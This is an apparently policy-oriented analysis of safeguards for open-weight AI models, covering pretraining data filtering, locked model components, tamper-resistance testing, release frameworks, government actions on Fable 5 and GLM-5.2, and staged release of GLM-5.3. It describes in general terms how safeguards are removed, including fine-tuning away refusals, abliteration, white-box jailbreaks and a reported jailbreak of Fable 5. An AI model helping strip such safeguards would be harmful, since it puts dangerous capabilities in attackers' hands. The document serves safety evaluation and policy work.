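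Filtering may protect larger models better or worse than smaller ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) covers models with up to 1.8 billion weights. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), it found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger ones. But larger models also learn from fewer examples and may work out missing facts from related ones. In the best-known attempt on a large model, OpenAI reduced the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, with no obvious effect. Casper and colleagues suspect that details of the filtering explain why this result differs from those of smaller experiments, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to check.

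Filtering can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so some researchers now filter parts of documents instead of whole ones. The paper on protein models describes another training technique that produces two versions of a model, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. A developer could then publish only the second version.

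### Releasing all but a protected part

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "partially protected open-weight" release, in which users can retrain most of the weights but cannot alter a small component that the developer has locked, for example by encryption.

Their component sits near the end of the model and lets ordinary answers through almost unchanged. During fine-tuning, it aims to block the gradient from harmful examples:

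$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = 0$$

where *L* is the training error and *h* is the information that reaches the component from earlier layers. Those layers then receive no signal about how to change, so they learn nothing from the harmful examples. In six combinations of model and test data, the attack success rate after fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. With one set of harmful examples, the component also blocked more of the harmless ones.

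The attacker in the tests had a single processor and about 100 harmful examples. The tests also excluded any attack that removes, bypasses or replaces the component, on the grounds that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That assumption most needs testing, because the model can answer questions without the component, so the protection depends entirely on the lock. Huang and colleagues tested the blocking but did not build a finished lock. A component that only interferes with training also gives no obvious protection against white-box jailbreaks.

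Casper and colleagues discuss stronger protections, in which a developer keeps some layers on its own server, ties the model to approved hardware, or publishes the model in encrypted form. Each has practical problems. Splitting a model between two computers slows it down, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Current methods for running encrypted models handle only tens of millions of weights, while the models that worry governments have hundreds of billions.

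A model with a locked or withheld component is not open-weight in the usual sense while the protection holds, because users cannot run or change all of it independently. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction and treat these arrangements as possible steps towards a full release. A hospital might accept a locked component if the model still ran on its own machines, but it would lose much of the benefit if every request needed the developer's server. Researchers also could not fully inspect or retrain the model. If the protection fails, attackers have an ordinary open-weight model. A developer should therefore not claim the full benefits of openness while also claiming that withholding a component makes the model safe.

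### Why filtering may suit biology better than cybersecurity

Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than for others. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with other teams' experiments in filtering out toxic text, which sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost any text, because neither requires precise knowledge. Facts about a particular pathogen, however, appear in a small share of documents, and a model that was never trained on those documents is unlikely to infer them.

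Dangerous cybersecurity skills are harder to separate from ordinary programming skills. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and test a repair has most of the skills it needs to exploit the mistake. A filter could remove descriptions of known attacks, but removing everything that teaches these skills would make the model bad at programming. It would also make the model less useful to defenders, who need the same skills to find and fix flaws. A developer can also build these skills without documents, as Z.ai did when it had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks.

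The evidence for this contrast is uneven. For biology, it comes mainly from experiments on small models, which used exam questions to test knowledge and didn't test the ability to make anything. Casper and colleagues also cite work in which filtering failed for narrow scientific topics, so filtering isn't guaranteed to work just because a subject consists of specific facts. For cybersecurity, the argument rests mostly on how closely attack and defence overlap, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. TAR's low scores on cybersecurity questions don't settle it, because a model can answer such questions badly and still be good at finding flaws in code.

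Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. Evo 2, which works with DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and the open version of ESM3, which works with proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Filtering is probably worth doing for general models too, since it takes few resources and seems to do little harm to other abilities. But a model trained on filtered biology data may still be dangerous in cybersecurity, and its developer would have to assess that danger as if the model had no safeguard.

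### The test a safeguard should pass

Qi and colleagues suggest a comparison with safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited claim, such as that a skilled team with $100,000, three months and access to published research cannot raise a model's score on realistic biological tasks above a stated level. The budget should match that of the most capable attacker who might share the result.

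People outside the company should test the claim that the safeguard survives release, and they should be told how it works. They should try fine-tuning the model, using white-box jailbreaks and giving it relevant documents, separately and together, and repeat each attack several times. The safeguard should be judged by the highest dangerous-capability score they reach with a model that still works well. They should also fine-tune the model on unrelated text. If the dangerous capability returns, the safeguard has only suppressed it, and an easier attack may well exist.

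No published safeguard appears to have passed a test this demanding. Data filtering comes closest, but O'Brien and colleagues defeated their own version by both fine-tuning the model and supplying it with information.

A safeguard that did pass should lower a developer's estimate of how much dangerous capability a release would add. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model would reach 60 on a test of dangerous capability without the safeguard, and that the best available model with its safeguards removed scores 20. If testers can get the protected model no higher than 25, the release adds 5 points instead of 40. If nobody has tested the safeguard, the developer should assume that the release adds 40. The developer should also test the safeguard again before releasing a larger model with it, since nobody yet knows how well such protection carries over from one size to another.

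## How release rules and governments have used robustness evidence

Existing rules require much less of developers than this. The table compares three industry policies with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. It shows whether each treats open weights separately, requires tests of a model with its safeguards removed, requires white-box tests, and allows a bad result to block a release.

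| Rule | Treats open weights separately? | Tests of a stripped model? | White-box tests? | Can the result block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No, all models have the same danger levels | Yes, on a version that almost never refuses | Not required | Yes, if OpenAI so decides |
| DeepSeek's policy | Yes, in three tiers | Yes, for the middle tier | None reported | Yes, if an internal committee so decides |
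| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | Yes, with lower danger thresholds | Yes | Yes, with full access to the model | Yes, if the developer so decides |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly, since safeguards must suit the method of release | In effect, since tests must match what real attackers could do | Not prescribed | Yes, if the developer or the European Commission so decides |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No |

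### Company policies

OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, requires evaluators to use a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", so jailbreak scores don't affect their estimate of what the model can do. If the model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company must put sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it.

For an open-weight model, OpenAI would have to show that safeguards in the weights survive tampering, and a white-box jailbreak that defeated them would count heavily against release. OpenAI did not have to show this for gpt-oss because it concluded that even a retrained copy of the model stayed below its High capability threshold.

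Meta's 2025 framework also allowed a test result to stop a release. Meta would keep a high-risk model inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. But its definition of critical risk depended more on what alternatives attackers had than on how easily they could remove the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework as evidence that developers admit their methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are poor.

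The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for stronger security around the weights of any model that reaches a critical level of capability, because anyone who stole them might remove all the model's safeguards. Publishing the weights would create the same risk, so this is also a reason not to release them.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter standard, under which developers would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. Their framework, by Tse and colleagues, divides potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model, and the best-resourced attackers have money and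 expertise comparable to the developer's. Tse and colleagues favour the stricter standard because publishing the weights gives the model to all four groups at once, and a professional team can remove its safeguards and pass the copy to ordinary users.

They also want lower danger thresholds for open weights. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a developer will tolerate *R* points of dangerous capability in attackers' hands, and its safeguards keep a share *s* of a model's dangerous capability from them. The highest score at which it can release the model is

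$$C_{\max} = \frac{R}{1 - s}$$

If *R* is 30 and a hosted model's filters and bans block half of its dangerous capability, the developer can offer a model that scores up to 60. If the developer publishes the weights and attackers remove every safeguard, *s* is zero and the limit falls to 30.

The framework requires developers to make an overall judgement rather than apply such a formula. They are to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once software companies and laboratories have better defences. This flexibility is reasonable, but two developers with the same test results could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the framework.

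The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A green model must pose an acceptable risk even in "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants", so a dangerous model cannot qualify as green through good refusal training. A yellow model needs further protections, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers only. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends its release and evaluates it again. If the developer discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, it must rely on hosting sites and others to limit the harm.

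White-box research directly informs these decisions. Tse and colleagues call tests of a maliciously fine-tuned copy "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also want testers to interfere with the model's internal activity, edit its weights, merge it with other models and compress it, since any of these might weaken its safeguards. Because safeguards have often failed such tests, a developer should report a wider range of possible risk for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. But a successful attack puts a model in the red zone only if the model is also dangerous.

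One weakness of the framework is that the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. Developers can use simplified tests for a model well below that frontier. As closed models improve, an equally capable model would qualify for lighter testing, even if it could do just as much damage. The framework also relies on companies to apply it to themselves. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no results on cyber capability or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai's next major release will be better evidence of its commitment than the framework is.

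### Laws and official policies

In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the US government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Federal policy has since relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. According to the German broadcaster DW, an executive order of June 2026 invited developers to show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

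The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due in January 2027 and could require tests of models whose safeguards have been removed.

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, including open-weight models. Developers that sign the Code promise safeguards that can withstand "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", taking into account how they release the model, and promise not to release a model unless they find its risks acceptable. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. A recall of published weights would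 remove only the copies that the developer or a cooperative website controls.

EU law is less clear about people who remove a model's refusals after its release. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's legal duties if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person could make a model much more dangerous and still fall far below the guideline.

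California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The developers choose the tests and the danger levels themselves, and no official can stop a release because of the results. But the state can fine a developer that said it would test a copy of its model with the safeguards removed and then didn't. The duty to protect weights from theft or tampering covers only "unreleased model weights".

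China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, concentrates on the people who download models. Tse and colleagues report that it wants developers and open-source communities to explain the security risks to users and specify prohibited uses. This could help a company avoid an accident, but it would not stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

In the summer of 2026, US officials evaluated GLM-5.2 for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They downloaded the weights and ran the model on the centre's own servers, so they could have removed its refusals before testing it, but they tested its safeguards only with prompts.

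Evaluators sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests both ways, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. An attacker could therefore get a great deal of help without any jailbreak by leaving out the reason for the request.

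In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, and public jailbreaks often reduced the detail in its answers too.

CAISI called its results a "lower bound" because they measured how easily people could misuse the model "through prompting alone". It warned that abliteration and other methods could remove the model's refusals altogether. According to an appendix, the evaluators left every model's trained safeguards in place and tested no abliterated version. To measure capability, they turned off only the closed American models' filters and other system-level safeguards.

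Testing a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed would probably have revealed little about cybersecurity, since the model already attempted every exploit-building task. It could have revealed more about biology, where the model refused some questions. CAISI's biology test did not check whether the answers were right. The evaluators could have asked the modified model questions with known answers and compared its results with those of the best earlier open model, also with its refusals removed. That would have been much better evidence of marginal risk than the refusal rates.

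CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came too late to affect the model's release. According to CAISI, the weights became public on June 16, and the centre finished its assessment on July 8 and published the findings on July 17. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. But they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they reported no tests of a version with its safeguards removed. Governments that want thorough results before a release will usually need early access to the weights, which a foreign developer has no obligation to give them.

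CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues published tests that Anthropic had run on the model after removing its refusals. This evidence about tampering came from a competitor, though a government body would have been better placed to provide it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Four days before GLM-5.2's weights appeared, the US government responded far more forcefully to a jailbreak of a closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

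Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the models on June 11, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take them down, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

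The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality. It therefore shut the models down for everyone, and customers lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The government blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said in a post that officials had warned the company and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Officials feared that dangerous cyber capabilities would reach the wrong people, and a Chinese group had reportedly gained access to the model. Another official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway.

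Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. In a demonstration the company saw, the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws, which the company found other public models could identify without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company.

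Both sides agreed that someone had got past Fable's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much this helped an attacker and whether Anthropic had refused to act. Anthropic's later tests support its view of how much the bypass helped an attacker. It found that weaker models could match Fable's results, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable for something they could do with a Chinese model.

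But Anthropic chose those tests, and they covered only what Amazon had demonstrated. Officials may have worried that the same technique would work on more dangerous tasks. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it had good reason to think so.

The suspension ended in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for "certain trusted partners" (letter quoted in Fortune, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises.

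Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, the suspension cannot have happened because they were weak overall. One jailbreak, and the dispute over how Anthropic had handled it, seem to have mattered more than the overall test results.

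### Why a repairable model faced stricter treatment

In June and July 2026, the US government was stricter with a model whose developer could repair it than with one whose developer could not.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that safeguards failed | One narrow jailbreak of Fable | No refusals on ten exploit-building tasks |
| Could the developer repair the model for everyone? | Yes | No |
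| Official response | Foreign access barred and the models offline for nearly three weeks | An assessment published a month after release |

Part of the explanation is legal authority. The US government can give orders to Anthropic, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing a model in China. Once the weights were public, an order to withdraw them would have achieved little. Officials have good reason to act where they can prevent harm.

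The closed models were also more capable. On a test of building exploits, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, at 57%. AISI also put GLM-5.2 several months behind the best closed models. Finding a bug is only part of an attack, so these results don't conflict with a headline in the trade publication SecureWorld that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs. A government could reasonably demand stronger safeguards for the model that could do more damage.

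Anthropic had also relied on its safeguards to justify the release. It offered Fable to the public because filters and refusal training were supposed to withhold abilities that it reserved for trusted partners using Mythos. A serious jailbreak would have undermined that argument, but not the case for releasing an open-weight model whose developer had shown that the model was harmless even with its safeguards removed. Z.ai had published no such evidence for GLM-5.2, at least on cyberattacks.

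These reasons support closer scrutiny of Fable, but not a rule that any jailbreak is enough to suspend a hosted model. The harm a jailbreak causes depends on how long attackers can use it. If they cause *h* units of harm a week for *t* weeks, the total is

$$H = h \times t$$

A weaker open-weight model can do more total harm than a hosted model because nobody can repair it after release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak of a hosted model causes 10 units of harm a week until the provider fixes it three weeks later, for a total of 30. If the open-weight model causes only 2 units a week but attackers use it for six months before a better open model replaces it, the total is 52.

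A hosted model could do more harm if the provider failed to notice the jailbreak or refused to fix it, as Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. A few days may also be enough for a disastrous attack. A government therefore needs the power to suspend a hosted model in an emergency, and Anthropic said it supported such a power if a law set out a fair and transparent process. Open weights cannot be suspended after release, so the most demanding tests have to come before it.

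The case is also a poor guide to how the government normally weighs robustness. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. On June 23, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made its specialised cyber model more permissive, and that this model outperformed Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. OpenAI's safeguards and customers may have differed from Anthropic's, so this doesn't prove the government was unfair. But without a published standard, nobody outside the government can check whether it treated the two companies alike.

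### What export controls can do about published weights

The order against Anthropic was an export control, and such controls work best when a company controls users' access to the model. According to Just Security, Lutnick probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Requiring a licence for every foreign user of an AI model was unprecedented.

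The controls also covered "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. A provider can do this by verifying accounts, though Anthropic had no reliable system ready, and people who download weights and run them privately have no account to verify.

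US export rules generally exempt technology that is already public. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Even the January rule would not have applied to GLM-5.2, which a Chinese company had published for anyone to download.

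Controls on chips can affect open models indirectly. In the June Axios article, Pukar Hamal of SecurityPal AI argued that China lacks the advanced chips and data needed to build a competitive frontier model. If he is right, chip controls may delay the next dangerous release and give defenders more time, but they won't necessarily prevent it. The United States has restricted exports to Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, since January 2025, and the company has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Chip shortages also don't stop people elsewhere from running copies of a released model on hardware they already have.

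The government might have more influence over an American developer that had not yet published its weights. It could try to require a licence for the release, although this could be challenged in court under the exemption for public information and the constitutional protection of free speech. Officials could at least consider tampering before release, provided they asked for tests of a copy with its safeguards removed and not just another report like Amazon's.

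## What staged release has and has not achieved

Staged release gives a developer time to test a model before its weights become public. The developer widens access in steps, for example from vetted partners to paying customers to everyone. It can use a stage to gather evidence about the model, to give defenders time to repair their systems, or both. Evidence is useful only if it could change the developer's next step, but repairs help even if the developer has already decided to publish.

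### What each step can teach

The table sets out the usual steps, most of which Thinking Machines includes in its proposal for releasing weights safely.

| Who has access | What the developer can learn | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners, through an API | What the model finds in real software and how much it helps experts | Ordinary misuse and all tampering with the weights |
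| Any customer, through a monitored API | What misuse people attempt and which prompts get past the safeguards | All tampering with the weights |
| Customers who fine-tune the hosted model | How easily further training weakens refusals or adds dangerous skills | White-box jailbreaks, and any training the provider blocks |
| Vetted researchers with white-box access | What the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
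| Everyone, with the weights | What people do with the model in public | Private use, which nobody can monitor |

A model could spend a year behind an API without anyone testing the main risk of publishing its weights. The provider's logs would record what people attempt when the provider can monitor and ban them, which is a poor guide to what they would do with the model on their own machines. Publishing the weights ends that monitoring, so the developer also learns little about misuse after release.

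A developer can fill most of this gap by attacking its own model. It already has the weights, so it can fine-tune a copy to comply with harmful requests, try white-box jailbreaks and test the results before any outsider has access. OpenAI did the fine-tuning part for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines did it for Inkling.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

The best-known early example of staged release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version with 124 million weights and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the largest in November.

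OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could tamper with GPT-2 by fine-tuning it to write propaganda. OpenAI published that finding alongside the full model, and it had never said what result would make it stop the release. Two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August, after spending about $50,000 on computing.

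Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA models, which had up to 65 billion weights. In February 2023 it began sending the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not recover them. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions.

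The GPT-2 stages lasted because OpenAI kept the largest model on its own computers until it chose to publish. Meta gave up that control when it sent out the first copies of its weights. A stage that gives the weights to many outsiders may therefore turn into a public release before anyone has learned much from it.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but withheld the weights. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later part of training. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes Z.ai's plan for "a staged approach to release", in which selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, with full access to follow in two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote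 a release framework with Z.ai, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

Z.ai had already tested the model with outsiders. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and a Tencent laboratory. With their help, the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. The testing gave useful evidence of what the model could do for experts, but it is unclear whether any of them could alter the weights or try to remove the refusals.

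The vetted partners also had less of a head start than the announcement implied. On the same day, SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was available through Z.ai's coding subscription. The subscription started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An attacker could therefore subscribe immediately, although Z.ai could monitor subscribers and planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

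Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, before those of the main model. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the release on August 27, after people had been trying the model under another name. Flash has 320 billion weights, and the main model has 753 billion. Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 in API charges, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026). Epoch AI's attempt on Chrome with the larger model had failed, so the two tests probably differed in difficulty. But if Flash is anywhere near that capable, delaying only the larger model left a serious part of the risk unaddressed.

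Z.ai published the main model's weights on August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had spent the two extra weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation. Of the protections Z.ai had described to Baptista and Chen, only the refusal training is stored in the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

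The company has said much less about what its evaluation found. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports results on sixteen benchmarks, three of them in cybersecurity, but all of them measure ability. The card gives no refusal rates, jailbreak results or tests of a fine-tuned copy. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

Z.ai also added a licence condition requiring companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before offering the model as a service. This may improve safeguards at the largest cloud companies, but smaller hosts need no review, and someone running the model privately can ignore the licence.

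### Whether any result could have stopped the release

Z.ai gave an approximate publication date on the day it announced the delay, before it had finished its evaluation. It did not say publicly what score or finding would make it wait longer. It may have had a private limit, but nobody outside the company could hold it to that limit.

The main independent assessments came after publication.

| Evaluator | Results published | Days after the weights |
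|---|---|---|
| CAISI | September 17 | 20 |
| Anthropic | September 29 | 32 |
| Irregular | By October 29 | 62 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | October 30 | 63 |

Anthropic's tests found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which is the sort of evidence a release stage should produce. By the time Fasano and colleagues published the results, Z.ai could no longer act on them for copies people had already downloaded. The model's Hugging Face page has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month, and Le Fil IA reported on September 30 that versions stripped of their safeguards were circulating.

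Earlier evidence might not have changed the outcome. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement. Z.ai published the weights eleven days later. Brockman works for a competitor and offered no new test of the model, so Z.ai had some reason to discount his warning. A result from testers Z.ai had chosen in advance would have been harder to dismiss.

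### Whether two weeks was enough for repairs

At the time of the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws it reported and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it. If software makers had not yet fixed any of the 2,383, they would have had to fix about 170 a day to finish before the weights became public.

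Some of them may have fixed flaws that Z.ai had not yet disclosed, and Z.ai may have reported some flaws long before August. Even so, two weeks is short by industry standards, since many researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. For a flaw reported on August 14, that period would have ended on November 12, eleven weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

The flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, so attackers without such a model were unlikely to find most of them in any given fortnight. Publishing the model changed that, because anyone who could run it might find the same flaws. Z.ai helped defenders by finding the flaws first, but it probably released the weights before most of the repairs could reach users.

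### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders more time. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic instead offered the model to members of Project Glasswing for defensive work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic supplied $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software.

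These members were a sensible first group because they could repair software that billions of people use. They found more than 10,000 flaws, but that total does not show how much safer the public became, because it does not measure how many were repaired.

The lead over open models lasted about twenty weeks if it ended when the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Other measures suggest a longer lead, including Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind the best closed models. Anthropic had also upgraded its partners by then to Mythos 5, which completed 247 tasks in a six-hour test of attack development, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3, according to Z.ai.

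Defenders got twenty weeks before an open model caught up, which was less than past trends suggested. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, and AISI had found open models four to seven months behind closed ones. Adding the two gives a forecast of 11 to 14 months. This forecast is rough because it combines different tests and assumes that both patterns would continue, but a developer that had planned its release stages around it would have expected more than twice as much time.

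Anthropic named a condition for wider access. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026) quotes a Glasswing update from early June, in which the company said it would first need "highly robust safeguards" that it had yet to develop. It released Fable 5, with new filters, on June 9. Perhaps it had nearly finished those filters when it wrote the update. But it had not said how robust they had to be, so outsiders could not check whether it had met the condition.

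Anthropic could rely on a vaguer condition than Z.ai because it kept the weights. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic took the model offline and later returned it with a better filter. Glasswing is therefore good evidence that restricted access can help defenders, but it does not test how to decide when weights are safe to publish.

### What Thinking Machines proposes

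Thinking Machines proposes something closer to such a test. Before opening the weights, a developer would give defenders early API access, let vetted defenders fine-tune the model, give vetted safety researchers white-box access, and offer the public monitored access. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supports. It would not have to publish the weights at the end, and a model held back one year could qualify for release later if defences had improved.

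The company also wants the stages to move fast enough that their lessons still apply. A defence built around one model may not help much if a far stronger one appears before the stage ends. This is a fair reason to keep stages short, but it also makes it easier to end one before the evidence has been collected.

Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service, so it has a commercial interest in recommending that step. The recommendation still makes sense, because hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt the model while the provider monitors them, and the provider can learn things about tampering that it could not learn from an ordinary API.

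The proposal leaves the hardest questions open, as Thinking Machines acknowledges. It does not define what evidence should justify moving to the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes in a model should pause progress, or how to measure whether society is ready. Suppose a provider catches two serious attempts at misuse during three months of monitored access. That could mean few people want to misuse the model, or that the monitoring missed most attempts. Without a rule agreed beforehand, a developer eager to publish could choose the first explanation. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

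### Conditions for moving between stages

The value of a stage can be written roughly as

$$V = p \times d \times L + G - D$$

where *p* is the chance that the model is too dangerous to publish, *d* is the chance that the stage reveals this and halts the release, and *L* is the loss that halting would prevent. *G* is the value of the repairs that defenders make in the meantime, and *D* is the cost of the delay.

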